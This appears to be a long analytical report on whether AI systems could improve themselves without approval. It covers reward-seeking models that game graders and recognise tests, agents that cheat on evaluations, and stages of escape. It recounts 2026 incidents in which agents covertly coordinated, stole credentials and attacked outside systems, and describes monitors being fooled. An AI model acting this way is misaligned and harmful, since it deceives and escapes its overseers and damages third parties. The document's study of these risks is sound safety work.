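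The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. It did less well on a model trained to please users, which still favoured the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a single RL run, which focused on capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the influence of the grader's preferences grew between the earliest snapshot and the latest. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership, or either against an invented EU law. The training seems to have specifically affected the model's attention to its grader.

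The same researchers went on to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

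The late snapshot's 87% rate of breaking promises was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents had not taught it to break them. The rate was only 9% when it had learned that honesty would score well, which shows that it could keep its promises. A committee that tested it under those conditions would have seen a largely honest model.

This evidence is limited. It comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the snapshots had not had the safety training that a released model gets. The technique also creates a new model and assumes that only its beliefs have changed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on how much RL a model has had, but the null result could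 also come from a poor set-up. Højmark and colleagues warn of this possibility when the method is used on a new model, and they needed many attempts to get it working themselves.

Further evidence comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had separately trained to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15, compared with 2.

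*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to explain why training would encourage a trait that nobody asked for. According to the equation, a trait spreads when it is correlated with reproductive success, whether or not it causes that success. In the paper's toy system, which had 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, the reward depended only on an action's quality. A trait that tended to accompany high quality still spread, while one that tended to accompany poor quality declined.

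*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for the speed of such changes under a common kind of RL, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem and the training compares each with the group's average:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here Δθ is how much a behaviour's weight grows, on a logarithmic scale, in one batch of training. The share of attempts that show the behaviour is π, their average score relative to the group is Ā, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose an unwanted habit gives attempts the same advantage throughout. At 20% of attempts it gains weight twenty times as fast as it did at 1%. Testers who looked early would have found something rare and slow-growing. (In practice the advantage should shrink as the habit becomes the norm, since the comparison is with the group's average.)

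Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. This is awkward for developers because variety is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, such as moving the coin around to fix the game player. That remedy fails with a competent reward-seeker, which works out what the grader rewards in each new environment and scores as well as an aligned model would.

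### Tests that the model recognises

A reward-seeker can treat an alignment test as another grader to satisfy. Højmark and colleagues reproduce transcripts, selected as striking examples, in which a model notices that a task sets the grader against the user, concludes that it must be a test, and sides with the user because it expects evaluators to like that. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

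Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 systems are misaligned. A test passes 95% of the aligned systems, which is 760, and misses 30% of the misaligned ones, so 60 of those also pass. Of the 820 systems that pass, 60 are misaligned. The test is useful because a pass cuts the committee's risk from 20% to 7.3%.

Now suppose the misaligned systems can recognise the test, so that it misses 90% of them. Then 180 misaligned systems pass along with the 760 aligned ones, and 19.1% of the systems that pass are misaligned. The committee now learns almost nothing from a pass. Yet the company's record looks better, because 94% of its systems pass instead of 82%.

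A second test would help if it failed independently of the first. With the same miss rate, 18 of the 740 systems that passed both tests would be misaligned, or 2.4%. But the 60 misaligned systems that passed the first test may have done so because they could recognise tests, in which case they may pass the second as well. If all 60 did, the misaligned share would rise slightly to 7.7%, because the second test would still wrongly reject 5% of the aligned systems. Running even ten tests may therefore be little better than running one if the systems can recognise them.

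A subtler problem is that retraining can teach a misaligned model to pass the test without fixing it. When a model fails, a company usually trains it further until it passes rather than discarding it. The first test caught 140 misaligned systems. Suppose that further training fixes half of them and teaches the other half only to pass, and that the aligned systems that failed pass on a second attempt. All 1,000 systems then pass, and 130 of them, or 13%, are misaligned. Højmark and colleagues suspect that alignment training increasingly works this way on capable reward-seekers. They cite earlier work in which such training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

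### Flaws that pass to successors

A mistake of this kind affects one model in an ordinary product, but in a self-improvement programme it can spread to later models because the flawed model helps to make the next one. The flawed model may write some of the training examples, choose which to keep and grade the new model's answers. If it has a blind spot, it is unlikely to notice the same one in its successor. Flaws can be inherited this way without any sabotage, though an AI might also tamper with its successor on purpose.

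Anthropic describes a possible future in which the rare misalignment in today's models compounds as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. A flaw can also become more serious without becoming more frequent. For example, a slight tendency to exaggerate results is a nuisance in a model that fixes bugs, but it could determine what the committee approves if the model runs a company's safety tests.

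Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody detects and every later generation inherits. The chance of at least one such flaw in ten generations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. No single decision looks reckless, because the committee accepts a risk of only 2% each time. To keep the total risk over ten generations below 2%, it would have to hold the risk in each generation to about 0.2%.

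That 18.3% is the chance of a serious flaw, not of a catastrophe. A flaw leads to catastrophe if it gives a system a reason to act against people once the system can succeed, and if people can't recover in time. A reward-seeking model could satisfy its graders at first and turn against people later. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. A model that seeks approval as a means has no reason to keep satisfying its graders once they can no longer help or hinder its goal. A model that seeks only approval isn't safe either, since in the extreme case it might try to seize control of the grading.

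In the approved programme, the third, fourth and fifth generations could therefore behave well for as long as the committee could retrain them. The committee would take the good behaviour as evidence of alignment and give the next generation more capability and more of the company's work. By the sixth generation, the model might write nearly all the code, run the training and carry out most of the checks. The committee's power over the model would then depend largely on the model's cooperation. If the good behaviour had depended on that power, it would stop at about the time people could no longer do much about it.

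### Whether automated alignment research could keep up

The strongest argument for continuing is that the same models could also find and repair the flaws. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. In the calculation above, no flaw is ever repaired. If each generation instead had a 50% chance of repairing a flaw it inherited, the chance that the tenth generation is flawed would fall from 18.3% to about 3.8%, and it would stay near that level however long the programme ran.

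There is some evidence that models can do this work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude agents a problem that mirrors the position of people overseeing AIs smarter than themselves: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

Gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

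A score of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents proposed the methods and ran the experiments themselves, and some of the methods that worked were ones the researchers had expected to fail.

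The result is impressive but has limits. The student and teacher were both small models. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another of their methods failed on the coding problems. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, within the noise, though they suspect their own set-up was at fault. The comparison with people was also uneven, since the two humans were tuning old methods while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited attempts.

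The agents also cheated by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, keeping whichever random variation scored best, and extracting some hidden answers from the scoring system. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block the first ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

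A later study comes closer to what the approved programme would need. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten known problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward-hacking. The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score and, for every problem, also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Ideas from 28 experienced human researchers did worse, but the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

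The same researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had missed most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit covering the ten problems. This was close to the 72% that the released Opus 4.8 had closed after Anthropic's full alignment training, though the audit measured only those ten problems.

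Cheating was rarer here. A monitor confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of those 39 became a method that the researchers reported. In its summary of the work, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its written reasoning, but it adds that this may not hold for future models.

Kahn finds the broader argument circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI by building more powerful AI. Pachocki does say that the strongest case for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AIs, but he also says that developers should scale only as far as their confidence in safety allows. Automated alignment research avoids the circularity when people can check the work without trusting the AI that produced it. If a misaligned agent proposes a way to reduce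 sycophancy, researchers can check whether it works on new tests. Wen and colleagues report that verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with those ideas would have.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated researchers are dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets their errors through. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as their reason for choosing problems with good benchmarks. They didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks, which an approved programme would apply to every new generation of models.

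Slow feedback is another difficulty. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about half an hour. Failures that appear only after an AI has worked independently for days would take far longer to study. Feedback on capability would remain easier to get, so the researchers worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. If the chance of an undetected, unrepaired flaw began at 2% and rose by one percentage point with each generation, the chance of at least one such flaw over ten generations would be 49%.

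The outcome therefore depends on which flaws the automated researchers can repair. Sycophancy has public benchmarks and a well-known remedy, so a 50% chance of repair in each generation might be realistic. If a flaw mainly helps a model pass its tests, the automated researchers would have no bad score to improve, and the chance of repair could be close to zero.

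## How an AI system can gain capability without permission

Once a company freezes its model, nobody approves a successor, so the model can become more capable only by getting past its limits. An escape that makes it more capable takes at least four stages, although the worked example treated it as a single event with a probability of 0.2. The agents in the 2026 incidents got much further in some of these stages than in others.

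### Overreach, persistence, acquisition and growth

An AI system overreaches when it acts beyond its permissions. To do this, it needs a reason, such as a task it can't finish by the permitted route, and a gap in its limits. Its training usually keeps it within its instructions. If the training fails, the system is probably working in a sandbox, a virtual computer with few connections to anything else.

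Persistence means that the system keeps running, or keeps some access, without anyone noticing. An ordinary AI agent loses everything when its task ends. To persist, it needs something that outlasts the task, such as a note that later agents will find, a working password or a copy of itself on another machine. Most attempts fail during routine operations, when the run finishes, an administrator resets the passwords or somebody reads the logs.

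Acquisition means obtaining computing power, money or credentials (the passwords and keys that give access to other systems). Stealing a password may cost nothing, but a frontier model runs on expensive chips, and whoever pays for them usually keeps track of them. Identity checks, spending limits and quotas are the common obstacles.

Growth means using those resources to become more capable. The easiest way is to run more copies of the model or let them work for longer. Training a better version requires the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), training code, data, many chips and successful research. Companies guard their weights, and a large training job is hard to hide from staff waiting to use the same machines. Each gain might or might not make the next one easier.

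The frozen model went through all four stages inside the company, using chips the company had already paid for, so it never needed money.

The chance of escape is the product of the four stages, each estimated on the assumption that the others before it succeeded:

*e* = P(overreach) × P(persistence) × P(acquisition) × P(growth)

If each stage succeeds two times in three, *e* is roughly 0.2. If overreach became certain and nothing else changed, *e* would rise only to about 0.3. Evidence that AI systems often exceed their permissions is therefore worrying, but we can infer fairly little from it about escape unless it also bears on the other stages.

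### What METR found inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the most direct attempt so far to measure the early stages. It covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR examined whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without the company's knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment would survive the company's security and monitoring. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored them.

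METR sorted the evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. METR tested them on several benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure.

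To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its bounds and how much it did to hide this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

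An AI's opportunity to act without permission depended on the safeguards. The best models still had to reason in ordinary language on hard problems, so reading their reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitors had caught plenty of bad behaviour, though their quality varied. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost at once. An AI has to do much of its planning in writing that monitors can cover, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

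METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

METR asked only whether a rogue deployment could start and survive, not whether one could train a better model. It also didn't cover customers' agents, stolen models or developers other than the four companies. The companies had some influence over the result, since any of them could have withdrawn silently and they could redact private information. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These concessions probably made the report more favorable to the companies, which makes its finding about small rogue deployments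 harder to dismiss as alarmism.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Less than four months after METR's window closed, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on an internal service. OpenAI had not permitted these agents to communicate or use the internet, but one of them got online on 26 May.

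An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled the next alarm did not learn of its significance. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and restarted the tests of the models' hacking abilities. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, then turned back to OpenAI's networks and gained full control of a research cluster.

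Hugging Face noticed the attack first, stopped it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it admitted responsibility two days later, almost ten weeks after the first message.

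At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research investigated the worst week and counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, though OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, tightened its security and paused some training. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the attack the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish on their own.

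The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a hacking exercise that its staff ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went beyond the exercise.

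In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems on 28 July, and its staff stopped every run within about an hour. They found no resulting real-world harm. AISI has since tightened its rules on internet access and is adding monitoring that works while a test is running.

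The figure of 10 out of 122 is not a reliable estimate of how often AI agents misbehave, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents used accounts and materials that an earlier one had left for them. The other five models did nothing comparable in 44 runs.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. In August it found a fourth, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In all four incidents, an outside partner's exercise described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

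Anthropic's October disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes milder behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that should have required a token or payment, and bypassed limits on a web tool. Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, told the agencies and briefed the White House.

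One case caused more anger than Anthropic's summary might suggest. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, as Anthropic had asked it to. The police complained that Anthropic didn't inform them for months, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

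### How far the agents got

| Case | Overreach | Persistence | Acquisition | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes | Almost ten weeks, across many runs | Credentials, servers, pooled computing power | Only by pooling effort |
| AISI's tests | Yes | Up to four days, with accounts left for later agents | Online accounts | None reported |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Yes | 10 to 34 hours per run | Credentials, after a failed search for money | None reported |
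| Anthropic's October cases | Yes | None reported | Restricted data | None reported |

The three organisations describe no AI system that reached the growth stage in the sense of training a better version of itself, changing its own weights or copying them to a machine outside its developer's control.

The July agents came closest to gaining capability without permission. OpenAI says they shared discoveries and pooled computing power across separate tests, which amplified their abilities well beyond what any one of them could have achieved alone. If capability growth includes growth through more computing power or more copies, this was a small, temporary and unapproved case of it. But only the group became more capable. Each agent still ran on the same weights, and the group depended on test runs that OpenAI could stop. The agents also coordinated rather clumsily. They got in each other's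 way, and one complained on the message board that others were ignoring its requests to pause.

Agents' unsanctioned actions also helped to shape a later model in a less obvious way, through training that OpenAI itself was running. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat. The training reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the later model more inclined to do the same. OpenAI does not suggest that any agent planned this.

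The persistence column can also be misleading. OpenAI's staff had started the test runs, so these agents were mostly running with permission, but nobody had allowed their message board or their outside access. The incident was therefore less than a full rogue deployment, though some of the agents' code was also running on Hugging Face's servers.

Still, the agents kept going for weeks even though they weren't especially stealthy. They crashed a service that OpenAI's staff relied on, and a team had seen some of their activity in May. METR judged that agents were bad at stealth, but that is less reassuring if nobody is looking hard. METR also judged that they couldn't withstand a serious effort to stop them, which fits the events fairly well. Rebuilding the service held the agents back for only a few days, because the staff who rebuilt it didn't know what they were dealing with. OpenAI began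 stopping the runs on 19 July, the day of the alert.

The circumstances also made overreach more likely than in ordinary use. All the serious incidents happened during hacking exercises, with some of the usual safeguards switched off so that testers could see what the models could do. OpenAI later repeated its test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software around the model, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

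Many of the tasks were also close to impossible. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that seemed to leave no permitted solution. But others overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior.

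Only OpenAI's agents defeated a working sandbox. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and Anthropic's partner had done so by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company reviewed recent tests that used its own sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources, although models had exploited several configuration mistakes.

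For the company with the frozen model, these incidents are weak evidence about how often a system doing routine programming work would overstep, but better evidence about what happens after it does. Hundreds of agents can find each other, share stolen credentials and carry on for weeks before the people in charge understand what is happening.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

The German broadcaster DW headlined its report, by Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, with a phrase that soon became common. A critic named Klingebiel, quoted in SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, objected that it lets the company off. OpenAI, he or she argued, was not admitting that it had botched an experiment but putting the blame on the model. (In the statement that Fatimah quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,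 calls it a "significant security incident", which is a better description.)

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes a similar point about Anthropic. The cause was a misconfigured test, and by this account the models simply believed what their instructions said about being in a simulation.

This criticism has a lot of merit. "Rogue" suggests a machine with its own agenda, and investigators have found little sign of one. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that both companies' models seemed to be trying to complete their assigned evaluations. METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents already knew how to produce the answers to their test. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it look as if they had found the answers legitimately.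 They didn't need to do this, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found them.

Confusion about what was real does not fully explain the models' attacks. Anthropic said in July that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it mistook them for part of a simulation. Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

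Some of OpenAI's agents went further from their instructions. They stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, so it is hard to describe them as still doing their assigned tasks. Others looked at the message board, recognised what was going on and refused to take part, so "rogue" does not describe them.

The stronger reply to the critics is that the boundary failed, whatever the agent's motive. AISI says of its own tests that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to leave the boundary alone. An agent that steals a password to pass a test exploits the same gap as one that steals it to avoid being shut down. This doesn't excuse the developers, who were responsible for the gap. Klingebiel may be right about who deserves the blame, but the incidents are still a fair warning about what limits will have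 to withstand.

Motive matters more at the growth stage. A system that is only trying to pass a hacking test has little reason to spend weeks training a successor. But developers also assign their agents AI research, where the task itself may call for a more capable model. An agent that cheated on such a task as persistently as OpenAI's agents cheated on theirs could try to gain capability only to finish the task.

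### The rogue replication threat model

METR described much of this in 2024 in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. In its scenario, AI agents outside anyone's control acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves, so persistence and acquisition reinforce each other. The copies need not be smarter than the original, but enough of them could do far more than one.

According to the summary in PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of rogue agents. It still gave low priority to setting a specific evaluation threshold for this threat, preferring to test underlying abilities, such as adaptation and general autonomy, that an agent would need for this and many other tasks.

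In its 2026 assessment, METR judged that a company making a serious effort could shut down a rogue deployment. This sounds more reassuring than the other judgement, but the two are consistent because they concern different places.

An AI agent running inside its developer uses machines that the company owns and can switch off. To run elsewhere, the agent would first have to copy its weights out of the company, but after that nobody could shut it down from a single place.

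The evidence on persistence and acquisition has also changed. In July 2026 hundreds of agents coordinated without permission, shared credentials and rebuilt their message board after OpenAI unknowingly erased it. The evidence on money has changed much less. During its incident, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency and tried to pay for a phone number with payment credentials, but failed. It found a free way around the problem, but it is much harder to get the chips that a frontier model needs for free. No agent in these incidents paid for its own computing power, which a population of self-supporting copies would have to do.

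## Whether an escaped AI could and would improve itself

None of the agents in the 2026 incidents trained a better version of itself, so there is no record of how well an escaped AI would manage the growth stage. Economists have equations for how AI research speeds up once AI does the work. These are usually applied to developers, but they also work for an AI that has escaped with a small fraction of its developer's computing power.

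### A growth equation for AI research

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers adapted a 1995 equation for the growth of ideas across an economy. For an AI that does all of its own research, it becomes:

Growth rate of A = k × (C × A)^λ / A^β

A is software quality, meaning how much useful work the AI gets from each unit of computing power. C is the computing power it spends on research. C × A is the size of its research workforce, because doubling either one lets the AI run twice as many automated researchers.

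λ (lambda) measures how much a bigger workforce helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The constant k covers how productive each researcher is.

An improvement in A speeds up growth by enlarging the workforce, but it also slows growth by using up an easy idea. With C fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Each improvement therefore makes the next one come faster if λ is greater than β, while progress fades if β is greater.

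Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an average λ of 1.40 and an average β of 1.01. On those figures, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. A developer whose software quality initially doubles every 4.5 months would be progressing ten times faster within about a year and a half.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate λ/β for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three fields the plausible range extends below 1, where growth fades. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Two researchers at METR (2026), in a note on a paper they wrote with other economists,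 call their parameter estimates very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Experiments may be the biggest omission. An AI doing research needs computing power to test ideas as well as to think of them, and it can't get more chips by writing better software. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that whether software improvements alone can cause an explosion depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If it replaces them easily, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. If it replaces them poorly, an explosion is impossible unless ideas get *easier* to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have caused one without any help. Ho and Whitfill tried an intermediate case, based on how much AI companies spend on chips and on staff. This cut their estimates of λ/β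 by about a factor of three, to below 1 in every case.

### What 1% of the computing power buys

Suppose AI already does all of a developer's research, the developer's software doubles in quality every six months, and λ is 0.5. A copy escapes with the same software but only 1% of the computing power. Because only computing power (C) differs, the copy's software improves at 0.01^0.5, or one tenth, of the developer's rate. At that starting rate, its quality would take five years to double. With 0.01% of the computing power, the starting rate would be one hundredth of the developer's, and doubling would take fifty years.

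The copy may speed up as it improves, but only slightly at first. If β is 0.4, its first doubling takes 4.8 years instead of five. In theory, the developer's software would have doubled 16 times by then.

For a developer with a fixed stock of chips, whether growth speeds up depends on how λ compares with β. For an escaped copy, λ also matters by itself, because it sets the penalty for having few chips. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a λ of 0.4. These are the times the copy needs to double at its starting rate:

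| λ | With 1% of the developer's computing power | With 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.2 years | 20 years |
| 0.5 | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1.40 | 315 years | About 200,000 years |

A high λ makes an explosion at the developer more likely but slows the escaped copy. The bottom row is too extreme to take seriously, which suggests that 1.40 is too high. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, whereas the original theory assumed the opposite. *GATE* notes that the most reliable estimates are usually of the ratio between the two parameters, so λ itself remains fairly uncertain.

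The equation also favors the escaped copy by treating improvement as continuous. Ord points out that each round of self-improvement takes time, which he calls the generation time. In his analysis, the runaway growth towards infinity that such equations allow can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and he thinks real systems would hit some limit well before that. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can take three months or more. A three-month run would take 25 years on 1% of the chips, so the copy would have to rely on methods that need less compute, such as training its existing weights further or rewriting the software that surrounds the model.

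### Ways around the shortage

An escaped AI could use other people's research to improve itself. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that if outsiders can easily replicate a new technique, rivals catch up soon after one laboratory's breakthrough. An escaped AI could also catch up by reading published papers. Or it could download a newer model, since the best models with public weights trail the best private ones by about four months, according to a May 2026 estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. If software quality doubles every six months, an AI four months behind would have software about 63% as good as the best, which is far better than it could achieve through its own research with 1% of the chips.

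An escaped AI can gain only so much by copying other people's advances. Some advances, such as the transformer (the design behind modern language models), help mainly in very large training runs. An AI that only copies also never overtakes the people it copies from, so they should keep the better AI and far more chips to run it on. Replacing itself with a downloaded model may also not serve the escaped AI's goals, because the replacement would be a different AI.

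More computing power would help, but at λ = 0.5, cutting the doubling time from five years to one would take 25 times as much, or a quarter of everything the developer has. METR (2024) initially expected rogue agents to struggle to earn money and get hardware, but concluded that there don't seem to be decisive barriers to their multiplying into the equivalent of thousands or even millions of people. If that is right, the copy's shortage of chips might be temporary. However, no agent has yet shown that it can pay for its own chips, and a quarter of a frontier developer's computing power would be hard to hide.

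The copy in the example has left its developer's data centre, but the frozen model never did. An AI that stays inside can read unpublished research and use the company's training code. Researchers presumably had ideas they hadn't yet used when the committee stopped training, and the model could apply those in weeks without discovering anything new. Its rapid gains are therefore more believable than the same gains by a copy on rented servers. It still needs enough machines for training, and METR judged in 2026 that agents couldn't hide a large operation from an active investigation.

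An escaped AI could also do great harm without improving itself. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, one frontier developer could run the equivalent of roughly 20 million of them at today's running costs, give or take a factor of ten. An AI with 0.01% of that computing power would do as much work as 2,000 experts working eight-hour days. A team that size could attack a great many computer systems without waiting fifty years to start.

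An AI's ability to improve itself depends heavily on where it is. It has a much better chance inside its developer's data centre. Far from there and short of chips, it would probably improve slowly unless most of its gains came from other people's advances.

### The case that it would want to

Some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Whether an AI wants to make paperclips or cure cancer, it can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power.

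Self-improvement seems useful for any goal, because a more capable system would be better at achieving that goal. The frozen model could therefore start training a successor without hating its makers or craving power. It only needs to want something, notice that it isn't very good at getting it, and see a way to improve.

The argument contains an assumption that is easy to miss. A more capable version helps only if it still wants the same thing.

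### Salib's reply

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, attacks that assumption. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), he argues that an AI considering a more capable successor is in the same position as people considering a more capable AI. It could create something that has other goals and is too strong to stop. (When he writes that an AI "fears" this, he means only that it would act as if it did.)

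An AI can create a competitor even if it adopts the obvious solution of copying its own goal into its successor. In Salib's example, a paperclip maker, AI1, copies its reward function into a stronger system, AI2. If the function rewards each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two systems will compete for steel.

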